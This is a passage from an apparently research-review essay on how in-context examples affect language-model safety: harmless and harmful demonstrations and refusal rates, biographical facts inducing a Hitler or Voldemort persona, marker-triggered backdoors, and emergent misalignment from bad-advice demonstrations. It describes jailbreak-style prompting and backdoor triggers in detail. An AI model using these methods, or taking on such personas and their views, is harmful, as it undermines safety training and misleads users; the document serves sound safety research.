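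Such a model might still answer, as the role-play experiments suggest. Its harm signal might also appear only after it starts writing the reversed rule. Chua and colleagues averaged the signal over the first 32 tokens of a reply, and the whole rule is shorter than that, so their results don't show whether the signal would rise before the model finished writing the rule.

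## Do examples of harmless help make a model help with harmful requests?

The habit of complying is easier to study than the reversed road-safety rule because the query used to test it is openly harmful. Researchers can count how often a model refuses that query, first with no demonstrations and then after demonstrations of harmless help, such as recipes and travel plans.

Earlier research used demonstrations of harmful help. As Dai and Patel recount, Anil and colleagues showed in 2024 that long runs of these demonstrations raise the compliance rate of safety-trained models. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* that harmful demonstrations overcame the safety training of Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B, but not that of Llama models. The demonstrations made harmful answers from the Llama models more probable, but the probability levelled off,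 and the researchers judged these models safe even with a very large number of examples. This plateau fits poorly with the belief-dynamics formula, in which enough examples overcome any prior.

*Representational de-collapse* studies the same conflict on a simple artificial task. Examples in the prompt progressively overrode what the model had learned in supervised fine-tuning, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The model's hidden states also moved back towards what they were before fine-tuning.

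An example of an assistant helping with a harmful request shows that the assistant does what the user asks, and that it does so even when the request is harmful. If showing an assistant do what the user asks is enough to weaken a model's refusals, examples of harmless help should weaken them too.

### Three hypotheses

Dai and Patel separated the two by mixing both kinds of demonstration in one prompt. Let $N_b$ be the number of harmless-help demonstrations, $N_h$ the number of harmful-help demonstrations, and $P$ the probability that the model complies with a harmful query. They compared three hypotheses:

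- Under the total-count hypothesis, $P = f(N_b + N_h)$. The model learns only that assistants do as they are asked, so a recipe counts as much as a harmful answer.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, $P = f(N_h)$. The model already helps with harmless requests, so more examples of this tell it nothing.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, $P = f(N_b, N_h)$. Both numbers matter, but not equally. Harmless help might raise compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

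The exception argument favours the harmful-count hypothesis, because it implies that adding examples of help with harmless requests doesn't change the odds between "always help" and "help unless the request is harmful", even when the prompt also contains examples of help with harmful requests.

Dai and Patel tested four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-3.1-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. A single model wrote the assistant's replies in both kinds of demonstration, which limited differences in style. The harmless requests in the main experiments came from general conversation and mostly had nothing to do with safety. The queries were 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks, and each model received every query with two random draws of demonstrations.

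A classifier called WildGuard labelled the refusals, and all other replies counted as compliance. This overstates the harm because vague or sanitised answers count as compliance, as they did in the tests by Mishra and colleagues.

Dai and Patel tested the hypothesis that compliance depends only on the total number of demonstrations. They fixed that total at values from 4 to 128 and varied the harmful share from none to all. If the hypothesis were correct, the compliance rate would stay flat as the share changed. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, the rate generally rose with the harmful share, so a harmless demonstration, such as a recipe, does not affect compliance as much as a harmful one.

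The results for GPT-OSS are less clear. Its compliance rate stayed low whatever the mixture. The differences were statistically significant at four of the six totals when the harmless requests came from general conversation, but at none when they were rewrites of the harmful requests. The model may distinguish the two kinds of demonstration, but neither affects it much.

The rewrites kept the sentence structure of the harmful requests. A third set contained harmless requests that sounded dangerous. For the other three models, both sets gave the same trends as general conversation. These models did not treat alarming but harmless demonstrations like harmful ones, even though wording strongly influences whether models refuse a query.

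### The effect on the odds

To choose between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful-help demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. They then fitted a logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1).$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the effect of harmless help. It is zero under the harmful-count hypothesis, positive under amplification and negative under dilution. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from no harmless-help demonstrations to $N_b$ of them multiplies the odds of compliance by $(N_b+1)^{\beta_2}$. For 32 demonstrations, the multiplier is $33^{\beta_2}$. The last column of the table shows the result for a model that would otherwise comply with 40% of requests.

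| Model | $\beta_2$ | Odds multiplier for 32 harmless-help demonstrations | A rate of 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 | 26% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 | 25% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 | 43% |

In two of the four models, harmless help roughly halved the odds of compliance. The formula also implies that most of the change comes early. The first harmless-help demonstration lowers Llama's odds by about 12%, but after 32 demonstrations, it takes 33 more to lower them by about 12% from there.

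OLMo fits the exception argument. Its coefficient is not significant, which doesn't prove that there is no effect, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large effect. The p-value of 0.11 implies a 95% interval for the odds multiplier of roughly 0.91 to 1.01.

The evidence for an increase in GPT-OSS is weaker. Its p-value is 0.011, and Dai and Patel fitted the same regression to six models and training checkpoints. If they had corrected for six tests, as they did when testing the total-count hypothesis, the result would not have been significant. The increase is also small. GPT-OSS complied with 10.3% of the requests without demonstrations, and at around that level a multiplier of 1.12 adds about one percentage point.

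The drops for Llama and Gemma are too large to be chance, but the help itself may not have caused them. Each added demonstration also makes the prompt longer, and length can raise or lower refusal rates. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's, initially about 80%, fell by at least half. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

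Dai and Patel cut every demonstration to 2,000 characters, so 32 of them come to at most about 16,000 tokens. That is far less than the most extreme padding, but GPT-4.1-nano's refusals began to rise after 10,000 tokens. A useful control would add the same amount of harmless text in which no assistant helps anyone. Without it, the regression shows that adding harmless-help demonstrations lowers compliance in two models, but it doesn't show that the help itself causes the drop.

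### Prompts with only harmless help

The regression can't test the strong claim that harmless demonstrations are enough by themselves, because every prompt it used also contained at least eight demonstrations of harmful help. Dai and Patel did run prompts with only harmless help, as one end of the range in their test of the total-count hypothesis. They chart the results without listing exact values, but other results in the paper help to bound the rates.

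Llama complied with 33.8% of the requests when it had no demonstrations. With 48 demonstrations of harmless help and 16 of harmful help, it complied with about 23% if the harmful ones came last and about 16% if the order was random. So Llama complied less often with this mixture than with no demonstrations, even though a quarter of the demonstrations showed an assistant complying with harmful requests. Its compliance generally rose with the share of harmful demonstrations, so prompts with only harmless demonstrations should produce even lower rates. This is strong evidence that the strong claim is false for Llama.

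For GPT-OSS, the low rates at every mixture are also evidence against the claim. Gemma complied with 22.4% of the requests at baseline and with 22% to 32% when the same 16 harmful-help demonstrations came anywhere but last. Removing those demonstrations should lower the rate further, so harmless help alone probably doesn't raise it much. OLMo's rate also rose with the share of harmful demonstrations, from a baseline of 15.7%, but there is less evidence about its rate when all the demonstrations are harmless.

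Other experiments have tested context that contains only harmless help. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) held dialogues of more than 100 rounds with seven models. Some dialogues consisted of ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon, so each round in effect demonstrated harmless help. The researchers also told the models to play one of eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. At first, models in character answered harmful questions more often than the same models without a character. As the dialogue went on, they refused more of them and approached their normal behaviour.

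In the dialogues made up of ordinary requests, the models also refused fewer harmless questions over time, so they weren't simply becoming more reluctant to answer, as they might if long prompts degraded them. But the instruction to play a character may just have lost influence as the dialogue grew, in which case the harmless help had no effect beyond making the prompt longer.

Results with retrieved documents are more mixed. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models harmful questions, with or without Wikipedia articles in the prompt. All five gave unsafe answers least often when the articles were harmless and irrelevant. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly answered 6.4% of the harmful questions with no documents and 0.3% with irrelevant ones. Part of the reason may be that a model trying to answer from articles on bird migration and tree collections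 won't find the information it needs.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found the opposite for Llama-3-8B, which gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time with documents that a filter had classified as safe. Those documents were retrieved for their relevance to the question, which may explain the difference. The model often added its own knowledge, despite instructions to rely only on the documents. So harmless context can weaken refusals in some settings, though these documents were not demonstrations of anyone complying with a request.

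### Order and format

The order of the demonstrations also matters. With 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, Llama, Gemma and OLMo complied least when the harmless ones came immediately before the query and most when the harmful ones did. The difference was about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Random and alternating orders produced compliance rates in between. GPT-OSS's compliance varied by only one or two points.

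When harmless demonstrations came both before and after the harmful ones, compliance was about as low as when the harmful ones came first. The models therefore seem to respond mainly to what is near the query, with the position of earlier material mattering little. The log-odds formula doesn't account for order, so it can't explain these effects.

In the experiments behind the regression, harmless help always came first, so adding more of it did not push the harmful demonstrations further from the query. Recency therefore can't explain why compliance fell. If anything, the order effects suggest that this arrangement probably understates the effect harmless help would have in a more natural order.

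The effect might be weak simply because the models ignore demonstrations once they recognise a harmful query. To test what else the models picked up, Dai and Patel started every demonstrated reply with the same words, either the neutral label "Answer:" or a phrase expressing willingness to help. With 64 demonstrations, Llama copied the neutral label in 86% to 92% of its replies, whatever share of the demonstrations was harmful. Across the same range of shares, its compliance went from 10.5 points below its baseline to 17 points above.

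Even when Llama refused, it usually put the label first. With equal numbers of the two kinds of demonstration, 87% of its refusals began that way. In these cases, it had clearly picked up the format of the demonstrations but not the habit of complying.

Gemma, by contrast, used the willing phrase in 52% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals, and the neutral label was about as rare in refusals. Dai and Patel infer that a decision to refuse overrides everything Gemma has learned from the prompt. OLMo was in between, while GPT-OSS tended to give a standard refusal without the demonstrated format. A developer could therefore find that a set of examples controls a model's format almost perfectly and still know little about how the examples affect refusals.

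### Why harmless help might lower compliance

Under the exception argument, the examples should have no effect, so the drops in Llama and Gemma need a separate explanation. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary help reinforces the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. On this view, the demonstrations are evidence about who is speaking rather than a direct test of the rule "help unless harmful", and such replies usually come from an assistant that refuses harmful requests.

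Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this idea in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded the internal activity of three models in their normal role and in the roles of hundreds of characters, then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the normal role. The resulting direction measures how close a model is to its default assistant persona. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and practical instructions kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away.

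Lu and colleagues then tested whether this position predicts harmful answers. They had a model answer an innocent question in one of 275 roles, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models at the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. A series of recipes and travel plans might therefore make a model less likely to comply with a harmful request by keeping it at that end.

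But the same study gives a reason to doubt the persona explanation. A model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message, and much less on its earlier position. In the experiments by Dai and Patel, the latest message was always a harmful request, whether or not harmless help came before it. The persona explanation therefore holds only if the earlier turns still have some influence after that message. The correlations suggest that they do, but those conversations had only two turns, and the instruction to play a role still applied in the second.

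Another possibility is that harmless help carries no evidence at all and merely weakens the evidence from harmful help. In the belief-dynamics formula, each further example counts for less than the one before. Suppose that this discount depends on an example's position among all the demonstrations, including irrelevant ones. If $N_b$ harmless-help demonstrations come first, the evidence from the $N_h$ harmful ones is

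$$g\left[(N_b + N_h)^{1-a} - N_b^{\,1-a}\right].$$

With the illustrative values $g = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, 32 harmful-help demonstrations add 5.7 to the log odds of compliance when used alone, but only 2.3 when they follow 32 harmless ones. Harmless help would then lower compliance in a mixed prompt without making the model more cautious.

Unlike the persona explanation, weakened evidence can't explain compliance falling below its level with no demonstrations, because the expression in brackets is never negative. Llama's compliance did fall below that level, from 34% to 23% or less, so weakened evidence can't fully explain Llama's results. Something in its prompts must have favoured refusal, perhaps the assistant persona or the added length. Gemma's compliance stayed at or above its baseline in the mixtures with known rates, so weakened evidence might be enough to explain its results.

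The two explanations also have different implications for using harmless demonstrations as a defence, a possibility Dai and Patel raise. If the demonstrations strengthen the assistant persona, they could help against many kinds of harmful requests. If they only weaken the evidence from harmful demonstrations, they would not help when the prompt has no harmful demonstrations in it.

### Why it might raise compliance, and how training changes this

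Examples of harmless help did raise compliance with harmful requests in one model that had not finished its training. The developers of OLMo publish checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. Their instruction-following models go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Dai and Patel repeated their experiment on the checkpoint from each stage.

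| OLMo-3.1-32B checkpoint | $\beta_2$ | Odds multiplier for 32 harmless-help demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | 1.38 |
| After preference optimisation (DPO) | −0.011 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |

The coefficients in the first two rows differ by about ten times the standard error of the difference, so the change itself is significant, not just one of the coefficients. Something in the preference stage removed the effect of harmless help. Reinforcement learning lowered the compliance rate further but left the coefficient unchanged.

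A small change to the exception argument can account for the original increase. The argument assumes that a model with the rule "help unless harmful" would answer every harmless request. Real models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and their picture of a cautious assistant may include that fault. Suppose that a cautious assistant refuses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of harmless requests, while an assistant that always helps refuses none. Each harmless-help demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of "always help" by $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, 32 demonstrations multiply the odds by

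$$\left(\frac{1}{0.99}\right)^{32} \approx 1.38.$$

The exact agreement with the table is a coincidence, since this calculation leaves out the discount for later examples. But the calculation shows that a very low rate of over-refusal could produce an effect of the observed size.

If this account is right, demonstrations of help with harmless requests that sound dangerous should raise compliance more than recipes do, because a cautious assistant is more likely to refuse such requests. Dai and Patel used these requests only with the four finished models, where the trends were the same as for ordinary conversation. The checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning would be a better place to test the prediction.

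Dai and Patel describe the increase more loosely, as a sign that refusal in the early checkpoint is entangled with general cooperativeness. They leave open whether the preference stage separates refusal from cooperativeness inside the network or changes the behaviour in some other way. It could matter that preference optimisation shows a model which answers to avoid as well as which to give, or that it changed more than the prior in the small models Arora and colleagues studied.

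A less interesting explanation is that practice with longer conversations might have taught the model to judge the latest request separately, since the demonstrations in this experiment are earlier turns of a conversation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of the data for Olmo 3, which has about 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for DPO, the preference stage. Both stages include safety data, so refusal was not new in the preference stage. But two sets of 5,000 pairs, labeled multi-turn, appear only in that stage. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the breakdown may not exactly match the data for the later 3.1 version.

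The result also comes from a single family of models, because few developers release intermediate checkpoints. In OLMo, preference optimisation removed the influence of harmless help on refusals, which is a different property from how often a model refuses. The result therefore does not show that preference optimisation generally makes models safer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference tuning slightly lowered average scores on tests of refusal and resistance to manipulation, compared with the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and attributes the drop to the prompts in the preference data.

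The order of the stages could matter to companies that adapt open models. They often fine-tune a finished model on their own examples, which adds a supervised stage after the preference stage. Dai and Patel did not test whether such a stage restores the influence of harmless help.

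## Can harmless facts add up to a harmful persona?

Examples of harmless help mostly failed to make fully trained models more willing to do harm, but biographical facts work differently. An AI assistant has no birthplace, so if it names one in a conversation, that suggests somebody else is speaking. Researchers first saw the effect of such facts when they trained models on them, and later got a similar effect by putting the facts in a prompt.

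### Training on a biography

In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography. Each of the 90 questions included an unusual formatting instruction to put the answer between two markers. After training, the model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a question included the formatting instruction, the model answered as Hitler might, even on subjects far from his biography. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Conditional misalignment*.

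When Dubiński and colleagues trained their own copies and asked for the model's name in that format, 31% of the replies contained "Hitler". They also asked open questions unrelated to biography, and 11% of the answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to people.

The researchers call this weird generalisation, because narrow training data changes behaviour far outside its subject. It is closely related to emergent misalignment, in which narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code, cause bad answers to unrelated questions. The biographical answers, however, contain no bad behaviour to copy. The persona also need not be a villain. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) mentions a model that took on the character of someone living in the 1800s after training on archaic bird names.

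### The same facts in a prompt

Berczi and colleagues tested whether harmless facts can produce a harmful persona without changing the model's weights. They put a varying number of facts about Hitler into the prompt as questions and answers, then asked one of ten questions, starting a new conversation each time. Five questions concerned identity, such as the speaker's name, parents and year of birth. The other five were unrelated to the facts and included what the model would do as ruler of the world and what it thought about women and men. They asked each question 20 times, which gave 100 answers of each kind for every number of facts. A second model checked whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the rest for alignment from 0 to 100.

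With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half of its answers, and by 15 facts it did so almost every time. GPT-4.1's rate levelled off at around 90%. Alignment scores on the unrelated questions fell at the same point as identification with Hitler rose. In their summary, the researchers report that Llama's average score dropped from about 92 to about 53, but elsewhere they put it at only 20 to 30 with 32 facts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. GPT-4.1's score fell only to between 70 and 80.

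The size of the drop also depends on the questions. On a broader set of 38 questions, which added topics such as daily life and science, Llama's score fell from about 91 to 74. Many of these questions leave little room for a dictator's opinions, unlike questions about political power and gender. A user asking ordinary questions would therefore probably notice less of a change than the drop to 53 suggests.

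The follow-up study by Kim and colleagues lets us check whether a long run of first-person answers unsettles a model regardless of whom the answers describe. Across nine personas and thirteen models, identity adoption passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless figures with almost no misalignment, but when the facts described harmful figures, the models voiced those figures' views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%. The facts were harmless in both cases, so the difference almost certainly comes from whom they describe. This is good evidence for the strong claim, at least for personas and for harm that consists of expressing views.

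### Personas tied to a format

Berczi and colleagues also reproduced the effect of the formatting markers without training. They filled a prompt with equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, such as a statement that an AI has no birthplace, and put markers around only the Hitler facts. When the final question used the markers, Llama identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Without them, it stayed closer to its normal persona. Moving the markers to the assistant answers reversed the pattern. A developer who tested such a prompt only with unmarked questions could easily miss the Hitler persona.

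Fine-tuned models can respond to much looser cues. Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent the Hitler persona by adding a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) to the training examples. The prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, which gave the odd answers an innocent explanation. Seven of the ten resulting models named themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time without the system prompt, but close to 100% of the time with it. In some models, an instruction with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back.

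### Reversing a persona with contrary examples

Ordinary assistant answers slow the shift to a persona when they appear in the same prompt as the biographical facts. They can also weaken a persona from training. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts without markers, then gave it examples in which an assistant explains, for instance, that it has no body and so doesn't wear glasses.

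After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the contrary examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the examples recovered only 14%. In the belief-dynamics formula, further training would strengthen the prior for the persona, so overcoming it would take more evidence. In models trained for one or two passes, the first few contrary examples strengthened the persona. Berczi and colleagues suspect that the question-and-answer format initially acted as a cue for the training data.

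In a model whose persona depended on the markers, contrary examples inside the markers lowered how often it identified as Hitler from 60% to zero, while contrary examples without markers raised it to 72%. If these figures rest on 100 answers each, as in the main experiment, the increase could be chance, but the fall to zero could not. Contrary examples in the wrong format may therefore fail to weaken the persona.

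### Why so few facts are enough

Biographical facts shift the odds because they fit one persona better than the default assistant, whereas harmless help fits almost any assistant. Still, it is surprising that six facts are enough. If the prior odds of the Hitler persona were one in a million, each fact would have to be ten times as likely under that persona as under the alternatives to reach even odds. A taste for Wagner is probably not that distinctive, so the model must have started with better odds. This makes sense because its prior reflects how often a person appears in its training text rather than that person's share of the world's population.

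Sturgeon and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 other personas. Average identity adoption was 10% with six facts and 50% with 32. Famous figures reached 80% to 100%, while the more obscure ones stayed at zero. Five of the personas were invented types, such as a Renaissance adviser, which probably lowered the average because there is no particular person for the facts to identify.

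Models also differ in how susceptible they are, and a persona's fame doesn't explain these differences. Berczi and colleagues tested the Terminator, a film robot that kills in a story set in 1984 and protects in one set in 1995. With the date set to 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44% of the time after a single example and levelled off at 70% to 79%. Llama, which had adopted the Hitler persona more fully, reached only about 30% after 32 examples.

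Three other datasets from the fine-tuning work (German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names) had essentially no effect in a prompt, even with up to 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must point to a coherent persona that is well represented in the training data, and that lists of places or foods don't. But fine-tuning on archaic bird names did produce a nineteenth-century character, so such a persona was available for at least that dataset.

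The exception argument is another possible explanation. A modern assistant can use a bird's old name without taking on another persona, so the bird examples fit the assistant about as well as they fit a Victorian and would barely change the odds between the two. This doesn't explain why fine-tuning on the same examples works, though repeated passes through the data might amplify a slight difference.

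### The role-play objection

The default assistant could also give Austria as its birthplace if it were playing a part. A reader who tried to replicate the Hitler experiment raised this possibility in the comments on the post by Berczi and colleagues. With 15 facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the user seemed to be piecing together somebody's profile, and it discussed that person's likely views on gender as someone else's. The commenter suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a role rather than changing persona in any deeper sense.

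The commenter had put all the facts into a single message, which may have encouraged the model to analyse them, while Kim and colleagues presented them as ordinary conversational turns. Berczi and colleagues did not rely on this difference in their reply. They had seen the same behaviour and agreed that persona induction through a prompt "is largely role-play", but maintained that many models still take on the character's typical behaviour. Their early experiments also suggested that fine-tuned personas are more often "realized", the philosopher David Chalmers's term for a character that a model has become rather than one it is only performing.

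Sturgeon and colleagues looked for the difference inside the network by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to separate true statements from false ones. They applied it to outdated beliefs a historical figure would have held, such as Darwin's belief in a substance that carries light waves, and to falsehoods on similar topics the figure would have rejected. If a model came to treat the figure's beliefs as true, the probe's scores for those beliefs should rise.

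With 32 biographical facts in the prompt, the probe's scores for the figure's outdated beliefs fell by 0.50, while its scores for other falsehoods fell by 1.38. The model therefore distinguished between the two kinds of statement, but the figure's beliefs did not score as more true than before. The gap was about three quarters as large when the facts came from a mixture of other people's biographies. The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, but the result supports the role-play interpretation.

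The same study gives less support to the idea that fine-tuned personas are realised. After models were trained on 300 answers in character, the scores for outdated beliefs moved only 5% of the way from the typical score for false statements to the typical score for true ones. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked these models whether they were sure of such a belief, the models defended it just 14% of the time. Unlike the Hitler experiment, though, this training used full answers in character rather than bare facts. Most of the real figures were scientists or historians, so the study doesn't show whether a model holds a tyrant's moral views as loosely as it holds Darwin's physics.

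### Does role-play make the harm less serious?

Someone who reads only the answer sees the same praise for a dictator whether or not the model is role-playing. Role-play could still limit the harm if the model keeps refusing dangerous requests while voicing a villain's opinions.

In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both with scores from 0 to 1. The adoption depth score reflects how firmly a model identifies and speaks as a character, and the value drift score reflects changes in its refusals and its answers to moral questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

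| Source of the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, persona tied to markers | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning without markers | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When the researchers asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused, while the other three gave advice. Asking the model to step out of character was also generally enough to end an in-context persona. So far, this suggests role-play is the milder case.

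But the system prompt caused the most drift, even though it is the most explicit form of role-play, telling the model to speak as Voldemort and answer in character. With only the name and no instruction to stay in character, value drift was 0.18. Making the role-play explicit therefore doesn't reliably protect a model from drift. The effect seems to depend on what the model infers the role requires, which a list of facts doesn't specify.

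The effect also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely moved from its normal behaviour when the examples were in its prompt, and even with the system prompt its adoption depth was only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. Marie Curie, a harmless control, produced deep adoption with almost no drift. These scores are fairly rough, because most came from eight samples per question and some measures changed greatly with the wording. One fell from 0.80 to zero when the researchers made the question less leading.

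The low drift for GPT-4.1 fits its modest loss of alignment in the Hitler experiment. Harmless facts can clearly produce harmful opinions in Llama and the more susceptible models in the study by Kim and colleagues. There is much less evidence that these facts make a model help with dangerous requests.

### Metaphors as a bridge between subjects

A biography can influence answers on other subjects because one person has views about many things. In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) propose that metaphors also connect subjects, since they describe one thing in terms of another. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Most of their experiments changed the training data, and only one changed the prompt. The table gives the main results for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

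| Change | Made in | Harmful answers before or in the control | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on poems before training on bad medical advice | Training | 24.5% | 53.8% |
| Masking metaphors in the bad medical advice, instead of random words | Training | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Masking metaphors in ten corrective examples, instead of random words | Training | 16.5% | 24.5% |
| Replacing a safe metaphor with a dangerous one in a good demonstration | Prompt | 20% | 40% |
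| Replacing a vague metaphor with a concrete one in a good demonstration | Prompt | 40% | 20% |

The first two rows cover questions about security and count answers in the two most severe of five categories. The other rows count only answers in the most severe category.

The poems are the closest parallel to the harmless facts, because none of them concerned medicine or security. But every model in that comparison was also trained on harmful advice, so the poems amplified the spread of harm but were not its only source. The poems' metaphors explain part of the effect. In a smaller model, masking them removed 37% of the increase on security questions and 56% on medical ones.

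The masking experiments relied on a language model to identify metaphors, and it was not very accurate. On text that human annotators had labelled, 49% of the words and phrases it flagged were metaphors, and it found 45% of the metaphors present. Hu and colleagues argue that missed metaphors would make the effect look smaller than it is. However, if the model tends to flag vivid or important words, masking them could also remove more of the harmful advice than masking random words does.

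In the prompt experiment, Hu and colleagues took a model that harmful training had already misaligned and showed it well-behaved medical answers as demonstrations, to see whether these would correct it. One answer compared fitness to a journey. When they changed the journey to a voyage across the Pacific, the rate of severely harmful answers doubled. Another compared pain to a "warning system", and changing this to a car's warning light halved the rate. The original demonstrations had already produced rates of 20% and 40%, so choosing a different example made as much difference as changing its metaphor. The round percentages suggest that the researchers used few questions.

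## When does a model copy the behaviour in its context instead of treating it as information?

In the persona experiments, the facts that led Llama to identify as Hitler appeared as the model's own earlier answers. An encyclopaedia article about Hitler contains the same kind of facts, but when a model reads it to answer a history question, nothing indicates that the facts describe the model. Other researchers have tested how much this difference matters by giving models the same bad advice and false statements either as past behaviour or as information to consult, then looking for emergent misalignment.

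### Emergent misalignment without training

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, showed that emergent misalignment can arise from a prompt, without fine-tuning. Each prompt held 16 ordinary questions with bad answers, all from one subject: medicine, finance or extreme sports. In one example, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education, and the answer recommends cryptocurrency. The prompt ended with a question on another subject for the model to answer. A reply counted as misaligned if a judge model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

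Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned replies 21% of the time, and three other Gemini models 10% to 13%. The rate was 6% for two Grok models and below 2% for the Kimi and Qwen models. With no examples in the prompt, the judge flagged only one reply across all the models, which described lawful ways to keep a neighbour off a lawn. Unlike in fine-tuning, examples of insecure code had no effect on the four models that received them.

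The models often seemed to recognise the harm, as 67% of the written reasoning behind misaligned replies mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. Afonin and colleagues suggest that safety training conflicts with a learned tendency to follow patterns in the context. But their prompts always presented the bad advice as answers for the model to continue, so this explanation may not apply to other kinds of text in the context.

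### The same advice in two forms

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of bad advice, on finance or extreme sports, in two forms. In the demonstration form, each piece appeared as the assistant's answer to a user's question, and the prompt ended with a space for the next answer. In the document form, the advice appeared word for word as material to consult, without the users' questions. The model then answered 64 broad questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers by the same thresholds.

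| Advice and test questions | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, all 64 questions | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Sports, all 64 questions | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Finance, 35 unrelated questions | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Sports, 35 unrelated questions | 31.4% | 1.4% |

One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home when the question followed the demonstrations, but suggested learning a few phrases of the language and getting to know people when it followed the documents.

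A single set of eight answers might happen to be unusually influential, so Liu and colleagues drew ten non-overlapping sets for each subject. The demonstrations produced more misalignment than the other form in every draw, by 11 to 41 percentage points for finance and 20 to 44 for sports. If the form made no difference, each draw would be equally likely to favour either form, and all ten draws for a subject would agree with a probability of $2/2^{10}$, or about 0.002.

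Some of the 64 questions concern money or physical danger, so reckless answers to them might just be more advice on the same subject. The researchers therefore removed every question that touched on finance, physical risk, medicine, crime or a vulnerable person. The gap barely changed on the 35 that remained, as the last two rows of the table show. It was also about the same when they grouped similar questions and weighted each group equally.

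The judge's errors don't explain the gap either. Human annotators labelled 320 answers without seeing which form had produced each one. They found misalignment rates of 31% for finance and 26% for sports after demonstrations, compared with 0% and 1% after documents. A further test used 35 new questions and four prompt layouts, and the gap was between 51 and 68 percentage points in every case. Those questions came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits, so the higher rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

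The theory of latent concepts offers one explanation. The assistant's past answers come from the same source as the reply the model is about to write, so reckless answers are evidence that the assistant is reckless. Documents written by other people are much weaker evidence about the assistant. In the belief-dynamics formula, the evidence per example, $g$, would be positive for the demonstrations and close to zero for the documents, even though the advice is identical.

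### An invitation to continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including headings and question-and-answer layout. Liu and colleagues presented the same set of financial advice in eight ways to find out which difference matters.

| Presentation of the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, ending with a space for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
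| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
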